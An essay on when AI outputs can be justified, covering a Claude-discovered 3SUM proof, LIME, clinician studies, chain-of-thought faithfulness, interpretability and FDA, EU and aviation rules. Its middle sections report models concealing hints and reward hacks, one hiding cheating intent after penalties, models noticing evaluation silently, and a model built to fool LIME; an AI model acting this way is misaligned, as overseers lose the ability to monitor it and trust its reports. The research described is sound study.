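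Suppose someone has a list of *n* whole numbers and wants to know whether any three add up to zero. The method taught in algorithms classes takes about *n*² steps, or a million for a thousand numbers. For decades nobody found a method with a smaller exponent, and many computer scientists came to believe the 3SUM hypothesis, that no such method exists.

They believed the hypothesis largely because many people had tried and failed to beat *n*². Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a note from about two years earlier that gives this as the main reason for accepting it, but describes the failures as worth mentioning and "not mathematical evidence".

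In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved the hypothesis by presenting an algorithm that takes on the order of *n*^1.9992 steps. The practical gain is negligible, since *n*² is only about 1% larger than *n*^1.9992 when *n* is a million, but any exponent below 2 refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm. An employee had asked an internal version to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it developed the algorithm instead, producing 16 million tokens (fragments of words) with no human input.

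The proof uses a known way to convert a 3SUM problem into a problem about selected entries in the product of two large tables of numbers. Researchers had developed this conversion to show that the table problem must be hard if 3SUM is. Claude found a fast method for the table problem, which the conversion turns into a fast method for 3SUM.

Other people can check this proof without knowing how Claude found it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended it. Anthropic then had a model write out the main results in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives a different algorithm that also beats *n*² and takes about five pages to explain.

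Claude's success rate on open problems is irrelevant here, because this proof would be valid even if Claude's previous 99 had all contained mistakes. Readers do depend a little on Lean's reliability. They also have to make sure that the statement Lean checked is the one they care about, because a formal theorem may not match the original informal claim, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*.

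A proof that people only partly understand can also justify its conclusion. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes another well-known hypothesis, about how long it takes to find settings of yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions. Claude discovered this proof too, and Lean has checked it, but its web page is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". Its readers resemble Susan, the imaginary scientist who had checked every computation in a simulation without grasping how the steps fit together. But they have a better justification than someone who has checked all the arithmetic in a cancer model, because each step they check is part of an argument for the conclusion.

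### Checking a long argument in pieces

Few people can check a long argument in full, so Zhang and colleagues ask when someone can accept a model's claim after checking only parts of the argument for it. They draw on interactive proofs from computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be dishonest.

Suppose a model outputs the claim that a conference schedule meets all 1,000 of its requirements, such as never putting a speaker in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks one requirement, an organiser who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the problem. By the rule of three, she would need about 3,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding it, so she would do better to check all 1,000 once.

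Some claims allow much more efficient checks. Suppose a model gives a table of numbers, *C*, as the product of two large tables, *A* and *B*. A verifier can choose a random column of zeros and ones, multiply it by *B* and then by *A*, and compare the result with *C* times the same column. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two results differ with probability at least one half. After 20 such checks, the chance of missing the error is less than one in a million, however the model produced *C*.

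People also make mistakes when they check. If someone does each check correctly 98% of the time, and every mistake makes a correct answer look wrong, they have only a 67% chance of accepting a correct answer after 20 checks. Zhang and colleagues show that several easy checks can still be more reliable than one hard check, if splitting the work makes each check easy enough.

Their guarantees require a known limit on how often a false claim can pass a check. A doctor can ask a model about a patient's tissue slide, but nobody knows how often her questions would fail to reveal a wrong prediction.

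### How LIME explains an output

When a model gives no argument for its output, developers often use a **post-hoc explanation**, which a separate method produces afterwards. One of the best-known methods is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME makes many altered versions of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the outputs, giving the most weight to the versions most like the original.

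Suppose a black-box model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from only two facts: whether he has a fever and whether his blood pressure is low. It gives 90% if he has both, as this patient does, and 10% otherwise. A simplified version of LIME tests the model on altered versions of his case and halves a version's weight for each fact changed.

| Fever | Low blood pressure | Model's output | Weight | LIME's formula |
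|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 1 | 81% |
| Yes | No | 10% | 1/2 | 28% |
| No | Yes | 10% | 1/2 | 28% |
| No | No | 10% | 1/4 | −26% |

The best-fitting formula starts at −26% and adds about 53 percentage points for each finding. In the model itself, a fever has no effect unless the patient's blood pressure is also low, and then it adds 80 points. A doctor who reads the formula as an explanation would think that a fever alone raises the model's estimate considerably. The formula also depends on how the four versions are weighted. If they all counted equally, it would add 40 points for each finding.

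Real models have far more inputs, so LIME has to sample the altered versions at random, and two runs can give different explanations. The altered versions may also not resemble any real case. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building a model that judged real defendants by their race but switched to an irrelevant feature when it received LIME's altered versions. LIME's explanations pointed to the irrelevant feature.

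Even an accurate explanation of this kind would describe the model, not the patient. If LIME correctly showed that the fever raised the estimate, the doctor would still need medical knowledge to decide whether a fever should raise it.

### Rudin against Babic

In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She pointed out that a post-hoc explanation can't match the model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are. She also showed explanations that highlight the parts of an image that affected the model's answer. In a photograph of a husky, the highlighted parts looked much the same for the answer "husky"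 as for the answer "flute".

One of her examples of a readable model predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest in three situations:

- the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20
- the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences
- the defendant has more than three previous offences

Rudin reports that this model is about as accurate as COMPAS, the program in the Loomis case. A defendant can check whether the court has his age and record right, and his lawyer can argue that age is an unfair reason for a longer sentence.

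Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen share Rudin's low opinion of post-hoc explanations. In "Beware explanations from AI in health care" (*Science*, 2021), they warned that such explanations give doctors a false sense of understanding. Unlike Rudin, they concluded that regulators should focus on whether a model is safe and effective in the hands of its intended users, and require clinical trials where necessary.

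The two positions conflict only when a black box is more accurate than any readable model. Rudin thinks this is rare for data such as age or blood pressure. Her case is weaker for images, where the inputs are millions of pixels. She and her colleagues have built image models that justify an answer by matching parts of a picture with parts of earlier ones, but a pathologist may not recognise the similarities the network finds. Babic and colleagues' argument is less convincing where a trial could miss a serious error that someone reading the model would catch, as with the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk.

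### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Ribeiro and his colleagues tested whether LIME could expose a bad model. They deliberately trained the wolf and husky classifier to rely on snow and showed some of its answers to 27 graduate students. Ten of the students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after LIME highlighted the snow. This was an easy case, because anyone can recognise snow and knows that it doesn't determine whether an animal is a wolf.

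Medical errors are harder to spot. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues reported an experiment in which 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute breathing failure, using written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without help. The researchers then showed them predictions from an ordinary model or from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that tended to report pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that affected the prediction.

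| Help the clinicians received | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have made the clinicians suspicious. Yet the heat maps reduced the damage by only about two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

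Written explanations can make errors harder to catch. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of fact-checking in which explanations from language models helped people work faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. They also cite evidence that "cognitive forcing", such as requiring people to decide for themselves before they see the model's answer, reduces overreliance on AI more than explanations do.

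Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have suggested that results like these occur because an explanation improves people's decisions only if it makes the answer easier to verify. Highlighting a suspicious spot on a mammogram can do this, because a radiologist can look at the spot and judge it. A heat map over a whole lung shows a doctor which areas the model used but not whether the lung is infected.

### What language models leave out of their reasoning

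Many language models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like an account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers can test whether it is one by secretly giving the model a reason to choose a particular answer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in six settings where a shortcut led to high scores. The model took the shortcut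 more than 99% of the time, but in five of the settings its reasoning mentioned the shortcut in fewer than 2% of cases.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. A model that answers "yes" to both is probably biased towards "yes", whatever facts it cites. They found clear signs of such a bias in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. The same model did very badly on Chen's test, which suggests that no single figure can describe how faithful a model's reasoning is.

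Using a hint takes almost no reasoning, so a model can easily do it without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that models were much less able to hide what they were doing when the task was too difficult to complete without written steps. A long chain of thought on a hard problem may therefore be more informative than Chen's results suggest.

That protection is weakening as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

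Unfaithful reasoning can mislead a doctor even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a family doctor's letter suggests pneumonia, and a hospital doctor gives the whole file to a language model. The model answers "pneumonia" because of the letter, but its rationale cites only the fever and the X-ray. The hospital doctor may think that two independent opinions agree, when the model has only repeated the family doctor's. She can still check the fever and the X-ray herself, and these are good evidence whatever caused the model's answer, but she should not treat the model's agreement as further evidence.

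### Reading the model's internals

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a network to find out how it produced an output. Anthropic's team long hoped to explain neural networks completely. According to Lindsey, this has proved difficult, and over the year to December 2026 the team shifted its focus towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

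One of the more successful methods translates a model's internal activity into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the numbers, but the description may not mean what it appears to mean, because the training rewards only the reconstruction.

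The researchers therefore checked important findings by other methods. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Lindsey says that Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour.

Other researchers are more hopeful about understanding networks directly. Many had stopped trying to interpret individual neurons, the basic units of a network, because each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron adds to a language model's output. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability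 company Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He thinks researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models, though he calls this a working hypothesis.

Understanding individual neurons would not automatically justify an output. Suppose researchers found that the breast cancer program's High labels depend heavily on neurons that respond to irregular cell nuclei. Pathologists already associate irregular nuclei with aggressive cancer and could look for them on the patient's slide, so this discovery would give her doctor a reason that others could check. If the neurons instead responded to a texture nobody had linked to cancer, the doctor would know more about how the program works, but the program's record would still be the only reason to believe the label.

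### Supervising process or outcomes

In 2022, the research organisation Ought argued that developers should build AI systems whose reasoning people can judge step by step. It called this approach supervising process, which means dividing a task into parts that make sense by themselves and checking that the system does each part properly. Developers train deep networks by supervising outcomes instead, adjusting the whole system until its final results are good.

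People already trust many conclusions because of the process behind them. Ought's examples include the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they built it from well-understood parts, following a well-understood plan. Archaeologists estimate the age of the earliest stone tools from the surrounding sediment, whose minerals record past changes in the Earth's magnetic field. They can never check the estimate against the tools' true age.

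Ought gave two main reasons for preferring process:

1. Some outcomes arrive too late to learn from, or never arrive. A developer can quickly collect millions of examples of what keeps people watching videos, but not of the effects of a policy over 30 years.
2. A system trained only on outcomes may learn to produce results that look good to whoever measures them but aren't.

Ought acknowledged that training a whole system on its final results nearly always improves whichever result developers are measuring, and that in vision and language, systems trained this way had replaced more structured ones. One reader of Ought's post objected that people who maintain a process-based system would face strong pressure to train it on final results too. Another answered that the maintainers would also worry about how a system trained that way behaves in unfamiliar conditions, which is a practical reason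 to keep the parts understandable.

Later research supports both sides. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained language models on school mathematics problems. Models given feedback only on final answers solved about as many problems as models given feedback on each step, but more often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to judge each step of a solution and another to judge only by final answers, then used each to pick the best of many attempts at harder problems. The model that judged each step picked a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the other.

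Developers then had great success rewarding outcomes. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a version of R1 mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps but gave up, partly because steps were hard to define and check, and partly because the model learned to exploit the system that judged them.

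Supervising a model's written reasoning can also make it less faithful. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when a model cheated on programming tasks, its reasoning often included an intention to cheat. When they penalised the model for such statements, it learned to leave them out but continued to cheat.

Steps may also be hard to judge in isolation. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

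Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where anyone can check the final answer. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about the tasks in Ought's first reason, which have answers nobody can check. The experiments do show that a right answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning, which matters most when people plan to use the same reasoning on questions whose answers they won't learn for years.

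### Which predictions can have their own argument

A reader can check a model's proof on its own because no further information can make a valid proof invalid. A medical argument, however, can fail even if every statement in it is true. For example, a rationale for diagnosing pneumonia may mention the patient's fever and the white patch on his chest scan but leave out his swollen leg, which suggests a blood clot. A doctor therefore has to check the patient's records for evidence the rationale omits as well as the evidence it includes. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which one person argued for an assigned answer and another judged it. Many of the judges' mistakes arose because the person arguing had obscured the relevant evidence.

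With that precaution, a language model's argument for a diagnosis can be worth as much as a doctor's. The evidence can be checked in the records or at the bedside, and a few findings usually provide most of the support. It matters less whether the model reached its answer through the argument it gives.

A recurrence risk may depend on thousands of weak cues instead. Suppose a program examines 2,000 independent features of a slide, each of which changes the odds of recurrence by about 1%. For one patient, 1,100 features raise the odds and 900 lower them. The net effect of the extra 200 is to multiply the odds by

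1.01^200 ≈ 7.3,

which takes a risk of 3.6% to about 21%. A doctor who cited the ten strongest reasons would account for an increase in the odds of only about 10%. She could print out all 2,000, but nobody could confirm them one at a time. If a feature appears on 50.5% of the slides from patients whose cancer returns and 50% of the others, researchers would need roughly 150,000 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably. They could test all the features together with far fewer patients, by comparing the program's predictions with what happened. But that would be aggregate validation, so the list of reasons would depend on the program's record for its support.

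Nobody knows whether the breast cancer program works like this. Its score may mostly reflect a few things that pathologists can already see, such as how abnormal the cells look. Researchers could find out by having pathologists grade the same slides, then testing how well a short formula predicts recurrence from those grades, the tumour's size and the lymph nodes. If the formula did almost as well as the program, doctors could use it and give patients reasons they could check. If it did much worse, doctors could explain the part of a patient's risk that the formula captures, but only the program's track record would support the rest.

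## What laws and regulators ask for

Regulators must decide whether doctors may use a program like ArteraAI Breast before anyone knows how much of its score pathologists could explain. Some rules require reasons that people can examine in each case, while others require proof that a system performs well.

### The FDA's independent-review test

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease normally counts as a medical device, so the FDA regulates it. In 2016, Congress made an exception for some programs that advise health professionals. To qualify, a program must meet all four criteria set out in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

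| Criterion | Example of software that fails it |
|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from tests or sensors | A program that reads tissue slides |
| It uses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or published studies | A program that uses continuous glucose readings |
| It supports a health professional's judgement and doesn't replace it | A program that tells a diabetic patient how much insulin to take |
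| The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so she needn't rely primarily on them | An alarm for sepsis, which leaves too little time for a review |

ArteraAI Breast fails the first criterion, so the FDA would regulate it even if it could explain every score.

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the program's inputs, explaining in plain language how the algorithm works, and describing the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The program should also flag missing or unexpected data about the patient. These recommendations aren't binding, and makers can enable independent review in other ways. But the recommendations show that the FDA counts a program's validation results, as well as reasons specific to the patient, as part of the "basis" for a recommendation.

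One of the FDA's examples is a program that reads a patient's medical record and latest mammogram report, then suggests follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but it fails the fourth criterion because doctors can't tell which information it considered or which variables most influenced its suggestions. They also don't know whether the developers tested it on separate data, or whether the people in those data resembled their own patients.

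A black-box model might pass if its maker supplied all of this. The FDA mentions machine learning among the methods a maker might describe, and a post-hoc method such as LIME could produce a list of influential variables, but the FDA doesn't say how a maker should show that such a list is faithful to the model. A doctor could therefore believe she had reviewed the basis for a recommendation when she had only read an inaccurate account of it.

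Software that fails any of the criteria must meet the requirements for devices, unless the FDA chooses not to enforce them. For most devices of moderate risk, the maker must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, meaning it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. ArteraAI Breast took this route, and its evidence included its validation study and the tests of whether different laboratories got the same label. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can go through a separate review, and the riskiest devices need full approval, usually based on clinical trials. These routes generally don't require the maker to explain individual outputs.

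Under US law, an explanation can partly substitute for proof of performance. If doctors can review the basis for a program's advice, the program can reach hospitals without the FDA checking its accuracy. This makes sense only if doctors carry out the review and notice mistakes. The FDA warns of **automation bias**, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, and in Jabbour's experiment, heat maps did little to stop clinicians from following biased models. The rules also protect patients only if the FDA enforces them. Hundreds of hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model without FDA clearance, although the FDA lists sepsis alarms as an example of software that counts as a medical device.

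In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on programs that give a single recommendation. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists this among the main changes from the 2022 version. The FDA still thinks such programs fail the third criterion, but it no longer intends to regulate them if only one option is clinically appropriate and they meet the other criteria. For example, a program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test could go unregulated. The FDA would still regulate a program that predicted a heart attack within 24 hours, because doctors would have too little time to review its reasoning.

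### The EU's rights to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. This right has exceptions, such as when the person consents, but even then she can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. She also has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

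A company can't avoid these duties by paying another firm to calculate a score. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract.

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring firm, had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the firm told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that, so she could check the firm's account, she should receive the formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and a list of scores from the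 surrounding twelve months.

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled that the firm had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a way that let her understand which of her data it had used. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the firm from explaining it. A complicated formula or a list of every step would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

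If a firm says an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much of it the person who asked for the explanation can see. Austria couldn't keep its rule that such requests are normally refused when they would reveal a trade secret.

The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation. A lender that uses a black-box model may have no explanation that is both faithful and simple, and the court didn't say what such a lender should do.

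Even a good explanation of a credit score wouldn't show that the score was right. Dun & Bradstreet could explain exactly how CK's address lowered her score without showing that people at similar addresses are less likely to pay their phone bills. The GDPR requires companies to keep accurate data, but as Mukundan and colleagues point out, accurate data can still lead to an unjustified conclusion.

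Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers decisions that significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex, it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

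The right in Article 86 applies to a list of high-risk uses that includes hiring and credit scoring. Medical devices are on a separate list, so the breast cancer patient usually couldn't use this right to ask about her High label. The Act's other rules for high-risk systems are closer to the FDA's requirements for devices. The Act requires providers of these systems to test them, manage the risks, achieve suitable accuracy and give users enough information to interpret the outputs.

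Most of the Act, including the new right in Article 86, applies from 2 August 2026, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But the amending regulation published on EUR-Lex in July postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify uses such as hiring as high-risk, so Article 86 seems to have little to apply to before then. For medical devices and other regulated products, the high-risk rules start on 2 August 2028.

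### Whether "what if" explanations help people contest decisions

The CJEU's suggestion about different data describes a **counterfactual explanation**, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been €5,000 higher". A company can produce one by changing the inputs and rerunning the model, without looking inside it.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish between helping people get a better decision next time and helping them challenge the last one. A rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have got him an interview. This tells him what to do next, but gives him no reason to think that the company treated him wrongly. To challenge the decision, he needs evidence of a serious possibility of error, such as the fact that he would have got the interview if he had been white.

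Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and the company usually chooses which to disclose. It could mention the internship and leave out race. It may also have to check combinations of features. A model might reject a black woman even if she had been white or had been a man, but accept her if she had been a white man. If there are five features the company shouldn't use, each with one alternative, it has 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations to check.

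Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to prove discrimination. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs, and employers rejected him because of his results on personality tests. Besides showing that better results would have got him an interview, he would have to show that his illness had affected the results and that it had little to do with how well he could do the job. Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find mistakes in the data or the calculation.

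Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. CK could then have found out whether a different address or sex would have changed her score. This would make it harder for a company to hide an embarrassing answer, but a person with ten attempts couldn't check all 31 combinations. The scheme would probably work better if a regulator or an advice organisation could run many more tests on the person's behalf.

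### How aviation regulators would approve learned components

Aviation regulators have usually required companies to show how their software meets each requirement. In the United States and Europe, companies mostly follow a 2011 standard called DO-178C. Suppose a system must warn the pilot when airspeed falls below 120 knots. The developers have to trace this requirement to the lines of code that compare the speed with 120, and to the tests that check those lines. They also trace the code back to the requirements to find any code that serves none. For the most critical software, the tests must exercise every decision in the code.

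This method shows very little about a neural network that finds runways in camera images. The code mostly multiplies and adds, and processing a single image may run nearly all of it. Whether the network recognises a runway depends on millions of numbers set in training, and no one can trace any of them to a requirement.

In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed "learning assurance", which shifts much of the checking from code to data and training. For the runway detector, it would work roughly as follows:

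1. The developers define the conditions in which the network will operate, such as the range of altitudes, weather and light.
2. They set requirements for the data and show that the images cover those conditions adequately.
3. They record how they trained the network and chose the final version.
4. They test it on separate images, looking for conditions in which it performs badly or small changes that alter its answer.
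5. They install it on the aircraft's computer and check that it still behaves as it did in the tests.
6. They monitor it in use, including whether it meets conditions outside the range they defined.

A reviewer can check the reasoning at each stage but can't follow how the network finds a runway in a particular image. EASA also wants explanations for developers and pilots, although it accepts that people may not be able to explain the network well enough and calls for other safeguards where they can't. For example, an independent system could compare the network's answer with the aircraft's position from satellite navigation.

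Learning assurance gives better grounds for trusting a network than one overall accuracy figure, because it shows where the developers looked for failures. It can't establish a very low failure rate when there are too few tests, so critical functions would still need an independent backup. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in use, which can change so much that the evidence used to approve it no longer applies.

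Under the July 2026 amendments, the European Commission must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes detailed rules for AI safety components in aviation, though it doesn't have to copy those requirements.

### Whether the public is owed explainable systems

The philosopher John Rawls argued that a state should justify its use of power with reasons that citizens can accept despite their different religions and values, an idea he called **public reason**. Jocelyn Maclure argued in 2021 that public reason supports a legal duty to explain automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. He rejects the objection that human minds are opaque too, because judges and officials work in institutions that require them to give reasons, and other people can question those reasons and appeal the decisions.

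Michael Da Silva disagrees with Maclure in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks the demand could mean two things. If it means that people must know how a system reaches its outputs, it faces the same objections as other calls for explainable medical AI, such as that their supporters don't agree on how much doctors or patients need to understand. If it means that the state must give reasons for allowing the system, an agency can do this by showing that it tested the system rigorously and found it safe and accurate. Those reasons can be public even if the model is a black box. Da Silva defends this mainly for lower-risk medical uses, and accepts that explanation tools may help agencies audit models.

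Da Silva's argument seems right for decisions about whether a device may be sold. A regulator can publish the evidence for ArteraAI Breast, and citizens can debate whether it is good enough. His argument is less convincing when an official uses a model to refuse someone a benefit. To appeal, that person needs to know whether the official applied the law correctly to their case, and they can't learn this from the agency's reasons for approving the model. Maclure's position is more flexible than a ban on black boxes, because he thinks institutions can sometimes solve the problems they pose better than new technical tools can.

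In *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, Ibrahim and Hudson (2026) argue that patients need explanations most after something goes wrong. British healthcare providers have a legal duty to tell patients truthfully about serious safety incidents. In the paper's hypothetical case, an AI system rates a confused 58-year-old woman as at low risk of sepsis, and she develops septic shock hours later. Her beta-blockers had slowed the fast heartbeat that the system relied on heavily. Staff can't find out why the system discounted her confusion, because the company won't disclose how it works. Ibrahim and Hudson say such a system could pass existing British checks, which focus on performance. They want high-risk systems to provide explanations for individual cases.

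The case supports a duty to investigate more clearly than a ban on black-box models. Investigators discovered the problem with beta-blockers, and they could enter a faster heartbeat to see whether the system's answer changed. The company's secrecy is a separate problem, which the law could fix by giving investigators access. But an explanation after the event comes too late for this patient. If doctors had known beforehand that the system relied heavily on heart rate, they might have realised it was unsafe for people on beta-blockers.

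### A case for each claim

Mukundan and colleagues would make institutions justify each important claim they base on a model's output. Their proposed **Validity Case** resembles a safety case, but it concerns what an output means and what people may do because of it. The institution would have to show three things:

- The model measures what the institution says it measures.
- The evidence supports the institution's interpretation of the result.
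- The evidence applies to the people and setting in which the institution will use the model.

They give the example of a university that uses test scores to predict students' later marks. Suppose that among students from equally good schools, one extra point on the test goes with 0.5 extra marks at university. One extra point of school quality adds 0.4 marks, and students who score one point higher on the test come from schools that are 0.5 points better on average. A model that uses only test scores will find that each point goes with

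0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7

extra marks. Its predictions may be accurate, but the university can't treat them as a measure of students' ability to learn, because they also reflect the schools the students attended. A student from a poor school might do much better with good teaching.

A black-box model could pass this kind of review. Diabetic eye disease causes visible damage to the retina, so there is good reason to think photographs can reveal it, and researchers can compare a model's answers with those of eye specialists. This evidence supports the model's diagnosis even if nobody can follow its calculations, but it doesn't by itself show that a clinic should use the model to decide on treatment.

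If the evidence doesn't support a claim, the institution would have to narrow the claim, withdraw it or find more evidence, and might have to reconsider earlier decisions. Mukundan and colleagues base this duty on a 2017 decision of India's Supreme Court that recognised privacy as a fundamental right, but no court has to accept their extension of that decision. Assessors may also disagree about how much evidence is enough.

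The proposal would put more of the burden on institutions than a right to an explanation does. CK had to ask why she had a poor score and then go to court when the answer made no sense. With a Validity Case, before the companies used the score to refuse her a contract, they would have had to show that it was good evidence about whether someone like her would pay €10 a month.
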